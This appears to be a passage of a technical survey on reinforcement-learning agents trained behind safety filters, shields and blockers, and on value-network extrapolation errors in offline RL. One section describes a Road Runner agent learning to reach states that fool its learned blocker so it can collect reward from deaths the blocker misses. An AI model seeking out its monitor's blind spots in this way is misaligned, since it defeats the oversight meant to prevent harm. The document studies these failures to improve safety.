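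The agent trained with both the filter and the safety reward succeeded without the filter in 92.7% of the rooms, even though the filter had prevented safety violations throughout its training. It learned to keep away from obstacles without having hit them. The designers supplied this knowledge through their formula for $h$, which gave the agent information at every step about how far it was from an obstacle and whether it was approaching too fast.

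Without the filter, the agent failed in 73 of the 1,000 rooms, compared with 10 with the filter on. That failure rate may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner. When the robot's motion was randomly disturbed, the success rate without the filter was 91.7%, and the rate for an agent with only the safety reward fell to 87.6%.

The method has also worked on a real robot. Yang and colleagues trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation, then ran it on the physical machine with no filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator directed it toward them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimeter steps, where a controller trained without the safety terms caught its feet and stumbled.

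The penalty worked here but only partly in Snake, possibly because here it varies with the size of the error and depends on something simple, the distance to the nearest obstacle. In Snake, the penalty is −100 for every blocked action and depends on a forecast of what the opponent will do. This explanation is a guess, because the tasks and algorithms also differ.

A newer removal test supports the idea that agents can learn from a filter's labels instead of from accidents. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains groups of agents to reproduce the filter's decisions on synthetic states in which a collision is near. Each trained policy then runs for 100 episodes without a filter. In one setting, the agents control their acceleration, so they have to start braking well before an obstacle. The only policies that collided on the training scenes in that setting were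 the two trained without the synthetic states. Their errors in reproducing the filter's labels were 0.55 and 1.8, compared with at most 0.063 for the policies trained on those states.

In some of these synthetic states, no permitted braking can stop the approach. A working filter would never let an agent reach them. The agents therefore received labels for part of the forbidden region itself, unlike the Snake agents and the robot in the square room.

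### Fading a shield out

Carr and colleagues compared removing a shield suddenly with removing it gradually, using six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent has to reach an exit while a faster robot is around. The shield, a mask, was on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. The program then either switched it off or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, and kept learning after the change.

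The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never present | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes. After it was suddenly removed, the agents had 1,867 violations in the remaining 4,000 episodes, failing in almost half of them. This suggests that the 1,000 safe episodes had not taught them to avoid the danger. Other agents started the same way but had the shield removed gradually, and they had 27 violations in total.

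During the fade, the program occasionally lets a forbidden action through. The agent may receive a negative reward for it and then changes its policy, while the shield still blocks most of its other mistakes. Carr and colleagues describe this as learning to mimic the shield, but the agents entered the forbidden region an average of 27 times per task and learned from what happened there. The method makes accidents rare, which is useful when occasional accidents are tolerable, but it can't be used where even one is unacceptable.

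Avoidance after the shield was faded out may also have a more ordinary cause. All six tasks give their reward for reaching some target, and a random policy rarely gets there. With the shield on, the agents found the reward early, and Carr and colleagues credit this experience for their later good performance. An agent that already knows a safe route to the target has little reason to try another, so it stays out of danger without having an accurate estimate of the danger.

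### Forgetting

An agent's learned avoidance can also fade as training continues. Saunders and colleagues saw this in their Pong experiment, where the agent received a penalty whenever the blocker kept its paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. At first, the penalties cut attempted catastrophes from about one in 166 observations, when the human overseer began labeling, to about one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames.

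However, the attempts never stopped altogether, and continued at a rate of 0.012 per episode, or about one in every 80 episodes, long after the agent had mastered the game. The agent might have been making them at random, because its policy gave every action some probability, or its training might have been eroding what it had learned. To find out, Saunders and colleagues froze the network in some tests and made the agent always choose its most probable action in others.

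| Policy | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices did not help while the agent was still learning. The rate rose to 0.079, or one attempt in 13 episodes. Freezing the network lowered the rate with or without randomness, and without it the rate fell to zero. The cause was therefore probably *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other data. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3.

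Successful avoidance contributes to the problem because an agent that stays away from the zone stops collecting examples of the penalty. It keeps adjusting its network to play better Pong, and because the weights are shared, these adjustments also change the probability of entering the zone. The penalty can't correct that probability until the agent tries to enter again. One remedy, called intrinsic fear, trains a separate predictor of danger.

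Without a blocker, each reminder of the danger comes from an actual catastrophe instead of a blocked action. Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent that, after the period of human oversight, was penalized for catastrophes but not stopped from causing them. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the best score the agent could achieve, so entering the catastrophe zone could never be worthwhile. The agent kept causing catastrophes anyway, at a low rate that did not appear to be falling to zero.

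Testing a frozen policy with the blocker removed gives little evidence of how an agent will behave if it keeps learning. The Snake agents played their 1,000 games with fixed policies, and in Pong the fixed policy that always took its most probable action made no attempts. If these agents had kept training, their behavior near the danger could have changed even if the danger stayed the same.

### A blocker that failed late

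In the game Road Runner, the blocker stayed in place, but the agent found a way around it. The player controls a bird that has to run from a coyote, and Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. Agents without a blocker often learn to time a death on this level so that they replay part of it, which earns them more points than playing the harder second level.

An early version of the blocker kept the death rate low for most of training. After 16 million frames, the rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the blocker apparently did not classify it as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, then retrained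 the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Training for millions of frames behind a mostly effective blocker had not given this agent any general tendency to avoid dying. The agent had been penalized only for deaths that the blocker recognized in advance. Deaths that the blocker missed earned extra points, so ordinary reward learning steered the agent towards these deaths. Saunders and colleagues compare its exploration to a random search for inputs that fool the blocker.

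In Pong, where the catastrophe was simple to recognize, the blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone. It even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone, so that agent had a perfect safety record behind the blocker despite having learned to seek the catastrophe.

### Masks for pointless actions

Agents trained with a mask that blocks pointless actions keep some of their skill when the mask is removed. Huang and Ontañón tested this on a resource-gathering task in μRTS, a simplified strategy game. The agent chooses a unit by selecting its square, then gives it an order, but on most maps nearly every square it could select is empty. The mask limits its choice to squares with suitable units.

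With the mask, agents reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. Without it, the same agents scored as follows:

| Map size | Return without mask | Orders to empty squares per game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 33.53 | 63.57 |
| 10 × 10 | 25.93 | 128.76 |
| 16 × 16 | 17.32 | 165.12 |
| 24 × 24 | 17.37 | 150.06 |

A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the largest map the agent wasted about three quarters of its turns. This is still far better than chance, because usually only two of that map's 576 squares hold a unit the agent can command, and a random choice would find one about once in 300 tries. Agents trained with penalties for invalid orders instead of a mask never averaged a return above 1 on the three larger maps.

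While the mask was on, the agent learned which units are worth commanding and raised their scores, but it did not learn that empty squares are useless. This gap matters more when there are more invalid choices. Suppose a useful choice has 100 times the weight of each invalid one. With 14 invalid choices, the agent picks one of them 12% of the time. With 574, it does so 85% of the time, although its preference for the useful choice is just as strong.

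A preference for good actions is much less useful when the blocked action is fatal. An agent that gives an order to an empty square can try again on the next turn. Three quarters of the moves on the large map were errors of this kind, and if even one had been a step over a cliff, the game would have ended. The experiment therefore shows that useful behavior can continue after a mask is removed, but it gives no evidence of safety.

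### How a penalty spreads to states the agent has not visited

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about what happens when an agent without a mask learns that an action is bad. The concern is that the agent may learn this too broadly. In a dungeon game, for example, the command to descend does nothing unless the agent stands on a ladder. An agent that has not yet found a ladder sees the command fail everywhere. By the time it reaches one, it may have almost stopped trying the command.

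The theorem covers policies that describe each state $s$ by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$, and compute the score of action $a$ as $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$. The last layer of a typical policy network has this form. The softmax function then turns the $n$ scores into probabilities. The theorem holds under two conditions:

1. In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one.
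2. The features of the unvisited state $s^*$, where the action would be valid, overlap with the features of the visited states. More precisely, $\phi(s^*)$ has a positive product with a weighted average of the visited feature lists.

The proof follows one training update. Let the *advantage* $A(s,a)$ be the amount by which action $a$ beats the policy's average in state $s$. By the first condition it is negative for the invalid action. The update, with step size $\eta$, changes the action's weights by

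$$\Delta w_a = -\eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\;\phi(s)\big],$$

where the average runs over the visited states. These same weights determine the action's score in $s^*$, which changes by $\phi(s^*)^\top \Delta w_a$. By the second condition this is a decrease. Let $K_T$ be the sum of the decreases over $T$ updates.

The changes to all $n$ scores in a state add up to zero, so as the invalid action's score falls, others must rise. The exponential function is convex, so with a fixed sum of scores the softmax denominator is smallest when all scores are equal, as they were at the start. It can therefore only have grown. Combining the lower score with the larger denominator gives

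$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \;\leq\; \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

With 43 actions, each action starts with a probability of 2.3%. Once the accumulated decrease in score reaches 4, the action's probability in the unvisited state is at most 0.04%. The bound is exponential in $K_T$ but not in the number of updates, because each decrease is proportional to the probability that the agent still gives the action in visited states, and so gets smaller as the action becomes rare.

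Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that this puts a floor under the probability:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the bonus and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. In their experiments with the largest network, $\beta$ was 0.002 and $\gamma$ was 0.999. For a largest reward of 1, the guaranteed floor is then $e^{-500{,}000}$, which is zero for any practical purpose.

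The prediction was tested in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Agents can descend only from a ladder, after killing eight monsters on the current floor. For agents without a mask, the probability of descending when they could fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. It recovered once they had stood on ladders often enough to learn what the command does there. When training ended after a billion steps, they scored 43.9, close to the 45.6 of agents with a mask.

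Invalid actions in Craftax have no effect and bring neither reward nor penalty. Their advantage is still negative because other actions earn reward.

The same spread could let a blocker's penalties protect an agent from dangerous actions in unfamiliar states. An agent that has learned in many permitted states that an action is bad may avoid it in a state it has never visited, because the states share features. But if the action has a positive advantage in the visited states, the same equation raises its score in $s^*$. That is how training in the first cells of the corridor can make "right" more attractive in cell 3. How far any preference spreads depends on how much the states' features overlap, and the formula has no term for danger.

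### The collapse of the masked agents

A mask prevents this suppression, because an action that the agent cannot choose causes no update. The mask also removes any training pressure on the network to represent when the action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's features in states where a given action was valid with its features in states where it was not. The correlation between the two stayed at about 0.8 or higher in masked agents but fell to about 0.3 for the descend command in unmasked agents.

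Early in training, the masked agents' networks still gave descending a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was impossible, and only the mask kept the agents from choosing it.

The study also reports a much worse failure, in which masked agents that scored 45.6 in Craftax with the correct mask scored −0.9 in a test meant to represent deployment without it. In the main text, Zabounidis and colleagues describe these agents as failing when their masks are removed. But the −0.9 comes from a test with *predicted* masks, in which part of the network, the classification head, estimates which actions are valid. In an appendix, they attribute the collapse to these agents having no such head. So the agents seem to have used a mask from an untrained predictor rather than no mask.

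Using an untrained predictor makes a large difference because it can forbid actions the agent needs. The score of −0.9 in Craftax fits this explanation, since the game subtracts 0.1 for each lost health point and an agent that lost nine points and achieved nothing would get that score. An agent that wasted a third or a half of its turns on pointless commands would probably have managed at least one of the easier achievements. In μRTS, agents that wasted three quarters of their turns kept more than 40% of their return. The collapse is therefore good evidence that a bad mask ruins performance, but only weak evidence about how agents perform without a mask.

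The repair trains the network to predict which actions are valid. During training, the true mask still controls the agent's choices, while a small classifier for each action learns to reproduce it from the same features that the policy uses. The training gives more weight to mistakes that would change the agent's behavior more, since an error about an action the agent would never choose does no harm. The classifiers reached 99% accuracy, and the feature correlation fell to about 0.4. Using its own predicted mask, the repaired agent scored 43.2 in Craftax, compared with 21.2 for a version trained without this weighting.

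The labels came from hand-written rules that mirror the game's code. They cover every action in every state the agent visits, including actions the mask blocks, so the network could learn that descending is impossible in a corridor without the agent ever trying it there.

The repaired agent still uses a blocker, but a learned one. An agent trained with the same classifiers but no mask did about as well under predicted masks, so the benefit came from the labels rather than from training with the mask.

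### Keeping the filter

As Oh and colleagues do, *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) calls for making the filter a permanent part of the agent, because the policy underneath does not inherit the filter's guarantee. Its method is still meant to make the underlying policy safer, because a filter that intervenes constantly can push a robot far from its intended course.

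*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deliberately makes each robot policy depend on its safety filter by using the same filter in training and deployment. The filter's corrections are part of the environment the policy trains in, so it learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. In the paper's running example, a touchdown game, the filter searches for the action closest to the policy's proposal among those a learned critic certifies as safe. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. The robot's safety therefore depends on how well the critic judges actions, including actions unlike any in its training data.

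## How value networks fill in states without data

A value network returns a number for every action in every state, including those that a blocker has kept out of its training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values a network assigns to state-action pairs it has never seen. These errors usually come from extending a pattern that the network has fitted to the permitted states, which can give a fatal drop the highest value.

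### Straight lines beyond the data

Each layer of a typical value network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinear function to the results. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network therefore computes a surface made of flat pieces joined at creases. Training moves the creases to where the data bend. Beyond the last data point there are no data to fit with another crease, so the last flat piece continues at the same slope.

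Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curves and examined their predictions outside the training range. Along any direction away from the origin, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. The predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the data. Xu and colleagues also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches a constant, with an error proportional to $1/t$ at distance $t$ from the origin.

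Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network learns a linear target correctly everywhere, even far outside the data, as long as the training examples extend in every direction from the origin. When one input never changed or always had the same sign in the training data, the networks extrapolated badly even though the target was linear. A blocker can restrict the data in this way, for instance by never letting a car roll backwards.

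In the corridor, a straight line through the rewards predicts 4 for the drop instead of −100. The network could represent the drop with one more bend at cell 3, but the blocker keeps that bend out of the data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) separates these two requirements: the network must be able to represent the true function, and the data must show every place where the function bends. Its example is a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent all fifty exactly, but after training on three of them it does not produce the other forty-seven.

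Other nonlinear functions give different shapes. Rocha and colleagues trained three small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at the right-hand edge, so a ReLU network that continues at this slope predicts 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. Each GELU unit grows in only one direction, but the trained network had units growing in each direction, so its output grew on both sides. At a distance of 200 from zero, it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

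An agent that picks the action with the highest value can still choose correctly despite large value errors, as long as the errors don't change how the actions rank. Its behaviour at the edge of a blocked region therefore depends on whether the fitted values rise or fall towards that edge. They will often rise, because engineers tend to need blockers where the task rewards the agent for approaching danger. The simulated car of Oh and colleagues, for example, earned more by driving fast near the wall. A penalty that grows with the size of the violation can make the values fall towards the edge instead. A network that continues this downward trend past the edge then undervalues the blocked region, which is what the designer wants in this case.

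### Drift towards an average

Networks with many inputs, such as those that read images, often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, or sketches of objects the models had seen only in photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved toward a constant, which was approximately the *optimal constant solution*, the best single answer for a model that ignores its input. For a model trained on squared error, this is the average of the training targets.

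Kang and colleagues traced the drift toward a constant output through the network's layers. Training leaves each layer sensitive to a few combinations of features. An unfamiliar input matches these combinations less closely, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced roughly the optimal constant. The pattern has exceptions, including inputs constructed to mislead the network.

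The drift can make an agent cautious. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to name which of ten kinds of object a picture showed, or abstain. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. The network learned to predict the reward of each choice, and the agent took the choice with the highest prediction. Always giving the same name is right one time in ten, so its average reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions for all ten names, including the correct one, approached −3.5 while the prediction for abstaining stayed at 0, so the agent abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained only to give the most likely name, almost never abstained.

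This caution came from the training data, which included many wrong answers and the penalties for them. A blocked agent's data leave out the bad outcomes. Suppose the corridor agent has a discount of 0 and has tried every permitted action equally often. "Right" has earned 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2, while "stay" has averaged 1.5 and "left" 0.75. If a state is so unfamiliar that the network falls back on these averages, the agent goes right. If each blocked attempt in cell 3 is penalized with a reward of −10, the average for "right" falls to −1 and the default becomes "stay".

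Such a default matters mainly after the agent has crossed the edge, because cell 3 itself is a familiar input and only its combination with "right" is new. A forbidden region often includes states from which the agent could still recover, and there an agent that falls back on its averages takes whichever action has earned the most reward elsewhere. Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning to future work, so their results don't establish that bootstrapped values drift in the same way as directly observed rewards.

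Rocha and colleagues attribute the two patterns to differences in network design. A network extrapolates in a straight line without limit when its output is unbounded, it has few inputs and no layer rescales its signal. Many inputs, rescaling layers or a bounded output make it more likely to predict a constant. A robot's value network that reads a handful of positions and speeds is closer to the first case, while one that reads camera images is closer to the second. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling number than an absurd one.

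### Holes in the data and regions outside them

Some forbidden regions, such as a pit in the middle of a floor, are surrounded by permitted states rather than at the end of a line. The network then has data on every side of the region.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, using a walk much like the corridor. The agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 in steps of at most 1, and the reward rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. They trained value networks on datasets covering different parts of this world and mapped the errors. The errors tended to be small inside or near the *convex hull* of the data and larger far outside it. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board.

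They also proved a bound for very wide networks. Let $x$ be an unseen state-action pair, $x'$ the nearest pair in the data, $d$ the distance between them, and $m$ the smaller of their distances from the origin. Then

$$|Q(x) - Q(x')| \;\leq\; C\left(\sqrt{m\,d} + 2d\right)$$

for some constant $C$. Inside the hull $d$ cannot exceed a fixed limit, but outside it $d$ can become very large.

The bound limits how fast the network's values can change, but not how fast the true values change. A neighbor's value is a good guess on Li and colleagues' line, where rewards vary smoothly, but a very poor one at a cliff, where the drop is only one step from cell 3. The smaller the distance between the fatal action and a safe one, the closer the bound keeps the network's estimate for the fatal action to the safe action's value.

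If the corridor extends to cell 8, cell 4 stays fatal, and some runs start on the far side, the drop lies inside the data. Rewards still equal cell numbers, so the agent has seen that going right earns 3 from cell 2 and 6 from cell 5. A straight line between these points gives 4 for going right from cell 3. Extrapolation gave the same wrong value for the shorter corridor, even though the entry action now lies within the convex hull of the data. More data on both sides would make the network more likely to value entering cell 4 as if it were ordinary floor.

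Designers often want a value network to fill in states without data. Li and colleagues deleted the data for two small areas on the way to the goal in a benchmark where a simulated four-legged ant has to cross a maze. Three leading offline methods then failed. Li and colleagues' own algorithm lets the agent use untried actions as long as they stay near the data, where the network's estimates are usually good. The deleted areas were ordinary maze floor. If they had been pits that a blocker kept the ant out of, the remaining data could have been the same, and the agent would have had just as much reason to cross them.

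### How an error becomes an attraction

Extrapolation errors can go in either direction, yet agents suffer mostly from overestimates. The reason is the maximum in the Q-learning update.

Suppose for the moment that going right from cell 3 is harmless and worth 30 at a discount of 0.9, the same as staying. The network has no data on going right and is equally likely to estimate 20 or 40, so its average error is zero. If the estimate is 20, the maximum over the two actions is 30, which is correct. If it is 40, the maximum is 40. The agent therefore values cell 3 at 35 on average, which is too high because taking the maximum discards the underestimate but keeps the overestimate. With four such untried actions, at least one is estimated at 40 in fifteen cases out of sixteen, and the average rises to 39.4.

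Bootstrapping then spreads the error to other states. Suppose again that "right" in cell 3 is fatal, and that the network values it at 40. The value of entering cell 3 from cell 2 becomes $3 + 0.9 \times 40 = 39$ instead of 30. The value of entering cell 2 from cell 1 becomes $2 + 0.9 \times 39 = 37.1$ instead of 29, and the value of entering cell 1 from cell 0 becomes 34.4 instead of 27.1. The path towards the drop therefore looks more rewarding than it is.

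In a table, the process would end there because the 40 would never change, but a network recomputes it. The values for going right from cells 1 and 2 are now 37.1 and 39, and a ReLU network that continues this line gives 40.9 for cell 3. This higher value raises the values in cells 1 and 2 again, which raises the value for cell 3 again.

To find where this ends, call the value of the entry action $x$. Going right from cell 2 is worth $3 + \gamma x$, and going right from cell 1 is worth $2 + \gamma(3 + \gamma x)$. Continuing the line through these two values gives

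$$x = 2(3 + \gamma x) - \big[\,2 + \gamma(3 + \gamma x)\,\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{4 - 3\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

| Discount $\gamma$ | True value of staying in cell 3 | Value of "right" after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 130 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 10,300 |

The calculation assumes that the network fits the permitted values exactly and then continues in a straight line, which a real network does only approximately. But it shows how an error of one point at a discount of 0 can become an error of ten thousand when the agent plans far ahead. Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Frictional Q-Learning* that the bound on extrapolation error for methods that keep an agent close to its data also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which they consider a serious weakness in long tasks.

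The values in the corridor eventually settle, but Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* that in other cases they grow until the program crashes. They call the mechanism *self-excitation*. An update raises the value of a recorded action towards a target, which depends on the value of some unrecorded action in the next state. Because the two values share weights, the update raises both. If the unrecorded action's value rises by $k$ when the recorded one's rises by 1, the target rises by $\gamma k$. The estimate catches up with its target when $\gamma k$ is below 1, but when $\gamma k$ is above 1, the gap between them grows with each update.

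At a discount of 0.9, any $k$ above 1.11 makes the values diverge. In a ReLU network, $k$ tends to be large for an action far from the data, because tilting a line moves its distant end the most. Yue and colleagues calculated that, in a two-layer network with two inputs, changing the prediction at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. With a $k$ of 4.5, the values would diverge at any discount above 0.22.

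The theory predicts that, for a two-layer network with a simple optimizer, the inverse of the value estimate will fall along a straight line and reach zero at a definite step, where the estimate becomes infinite. Yue and colleagues fitted the line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and used it to predict that training would break down at step 605. When they continued training, it broke down at that step.

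### Agents that learned from fixed records

Most of the experimental evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning. Experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but they made the problem widely known, and their design separates the possible causes well.

They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, and an algorithm called DDPG, which trains a critic and a policy together. In each of three conditions, an agent learned from a million steps of somebody else's experience:

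- **Final buffer.** The data came from the whole training run of another DDPG agent, with a lot of random noise added to its actions so that it would try many things.
- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side on the same growing dataset, but only one of them acted in the world. Its actions had less noise.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent supplied expert data.

In all three conditions, the agent that could not act did much worse than the agent that collected the data. In the concurrent condition, both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same experiences, but there was a large gap between them in every trial. The acting agent's value estimates were stable, while the passive agent's diverged. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tended to try it, and the disappointing result went into the data. The passive agent overrated different actions, which the acting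 agent did not try, so the data did not correct those estimates.

The imitation condition comes closest to training behind a blocker, because an expert's records also contain few bad actions. The agent would have done well if it had copied the expert. But its network assigned higher values to actions the expert had never taken, so the agent soon began to choose those actions, and it failed to learn the task.

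Hopper's actions are continuous, so some are always untried. Atari games have only a small set of actions, but *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that the offline methods of the time also performed worse on these games than the policy that supplied the data. The algorithms whose value estimates stayed stable performed best.

A later experiment removed another suspected cause of failure, an inaccurate model of the world. Many offline methods learn such a model from the data, then let the agent practice in it. Each practice run starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps, to keep the model's errors from building up. Researchers generally blamed any remaining failures on the model's inaccuracy. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator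 and left everything else unchanged. The table gives normalized scores on three robot tasks for a leading method, MOBILE, and for a corrected method the paper proposes.

| Task | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | Corrected method, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Training with a perfect model ruined two of the three results. Sims and colleagues attribute this to the short practice runs. Some states are so far from the recorded ones that the agent can reach them only on the last step of a run. They call these states *edge-of-reach*. The update for the previous step uses the estimated value of such a state in its target, but the run ends before the agent can act from that state, so no update ever corrects the estimate. When this training failed, the value estimates rose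 so high that only rewards of about 100 million per step could have justified them, yet no reward exceeded 10.

MOBILE and similar methods avoided the problem by luck. They subtract a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain, and it is usually uncertain in the remote states where the problem occurs. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so using one removes the penalty and the protection it gave. The corrected method lowers the values directly by training several value networks and using the lowest estimate.

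Sims and colleagues also watched the failure develop in a simple two-dimensional world, where practice runs lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent improved for the first 25 rounds of training. Then it began heading for places it had no data on, and after about 160 rounds it regularly reached edge-of-reach states. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point on the rim, regardless of the reward. When the researchers inserted the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states used in training, the agent learned the task.

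The entry action in the corridor is like these states because every update for cell 3 may use its value, but no update corrects it. A careless designer could also create true edge-of-reach states with a blocker. If a supervisor stops a robot just short of danger by ending the run, and the program records this as an ordinary time limit, the learner bootstraps from a state in which it has never acted.

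### Where the highest values are

If network values tend to keep rising beyond the data, the highest-valued actions should lie at the limits of what the agent can do. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tests this on standard robot datasets. The networks learned only from recorded actions, with no maximum in the update, so self-excitation cannot explain the outcome. A separate procedure searched for the highest-valued action in each state. The table gives the average size of the actions as a fraction of the largest possible.

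| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued, with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pen-spinning hand | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The networks gave their highest values to actions at the edge of the possible range, even though the recorded actions were more moderate. Similarly, if an engineer limits a motor's thrust to well below its maximum, a network trained only on permitted thrusts may well give its highest value to full power.

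The last column covers a common remedy, *layer normalization*, which rescales the signal inside each layer to a standard size so that an extreme input can't produce an arbitrarily extreme output. Yue and colleagues show that it keeps $k$ small for distant actions and stops the runaway growth. It helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the usual data, adding it raised one well-known method's total score over nine tasks from 50 to 300. But it hardly changed which actions had the highest values. Normalization keeps the value of an untried action finite, but an untried action valued at 40 still ranks above another action valued at 30.

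The 2025 paper therefore adds two measures to lower the values outside the data. One multiplies all rewards by a large factor while keeping layer normalization. The larger scale makes the network distinguish more finely between similar inputs, so raising the values of recorded actions has less effect on the rest. The values outside the data then stay closer to their starting point near zero. This helps only if the recorded values are positive. If every reward were negative, values near zero would be the highest, and the agent would be drawn outside the data, as the corridor agent was once it lost 5 points at every step.

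The other measure trains the network to give the lowest possible value to actions the robot cannot perform because they are 100 to 1,000 times larger than its real limit. This makes the network's value estimates slope downwards away from the data. The method performed worse when the penalized actions were much closer to the real limit, probably because the penalty interfered with the values of useful actions. With both measures, the method averaged 81.6 on eight ant-maze datasets, compared with 60.6 for the best of ten earlier methods.

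Both measures keep the agent among actions whose values it has evidence for, which whole families of algorithms do more directly. They don't make the network more accurate. In the paper's toy example, the true value keeps rising outside the data, so the lowered predictions are further from the truth. Penalizing impossible actions is still attractive to anyone who uses a blocker, because no one has to see a disaster to know that a motor cannot deliver a thousand times its maximum thrust. It would probably do little about a pit in the middle of the floor, where data on all sides keep the predicted values from falling.

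### What a blocked agent can correct

An agent that learns online can correct its overestimates. As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, it goes to the overrated state, collects data there and lowers its estimate, so the error even helps it explore. An offline agent never gets this correction, and a blocked agent gets it only for some actions. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a set-up called *tandem reinforcement learning*, which pairs an active agent that collects data with a passive one that learns only from that data. In these terms, a blocked agent is active for permitted actions and passive for entry actions.

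A blocked agent's errors are therefore distributed differently from an offline agent's. An offline agent may overrate actions almost anywhere, and it is likely to do badly once it starts acting. A blocked agent keeps trying whatever it overrates, so its estimates for permitted actions improve. The large overestimates that remain after long training will mostly be at the edge of the forbidden region. While the blocker is on, these errors have little effect on the agent's performance, so they can't be detected from its returns.

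The result at the edge depends on how the program records interventions. If it credits only the executed action, the learner gets no data on the entry action, as in offline learning, and the loop that led to 130 can occur here too. Crediting the proposed action breaks the loop, because each attempt pulls the value of "right" down to 30, or to 17 with a fine of 10. An offline learner cannot make this correction because it cannot propose an action and observe the result.

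Yue and colleagues caution that their analysis does not cover online learning, where new data keep disturbing the steady growth it describes. Their one online test suggests that layer normalization also helps there. Online agents normally bootstrap from a slowly updated copy of the value network, which dampens the feedback. On two robot tasks, agents without the copy scored close to zero, but with layer normalization they scored as well as agents that used the copy. Kim and Lee treat extrapolation error as a current problem for any agent that learns from stored experience, including one still collecting it.

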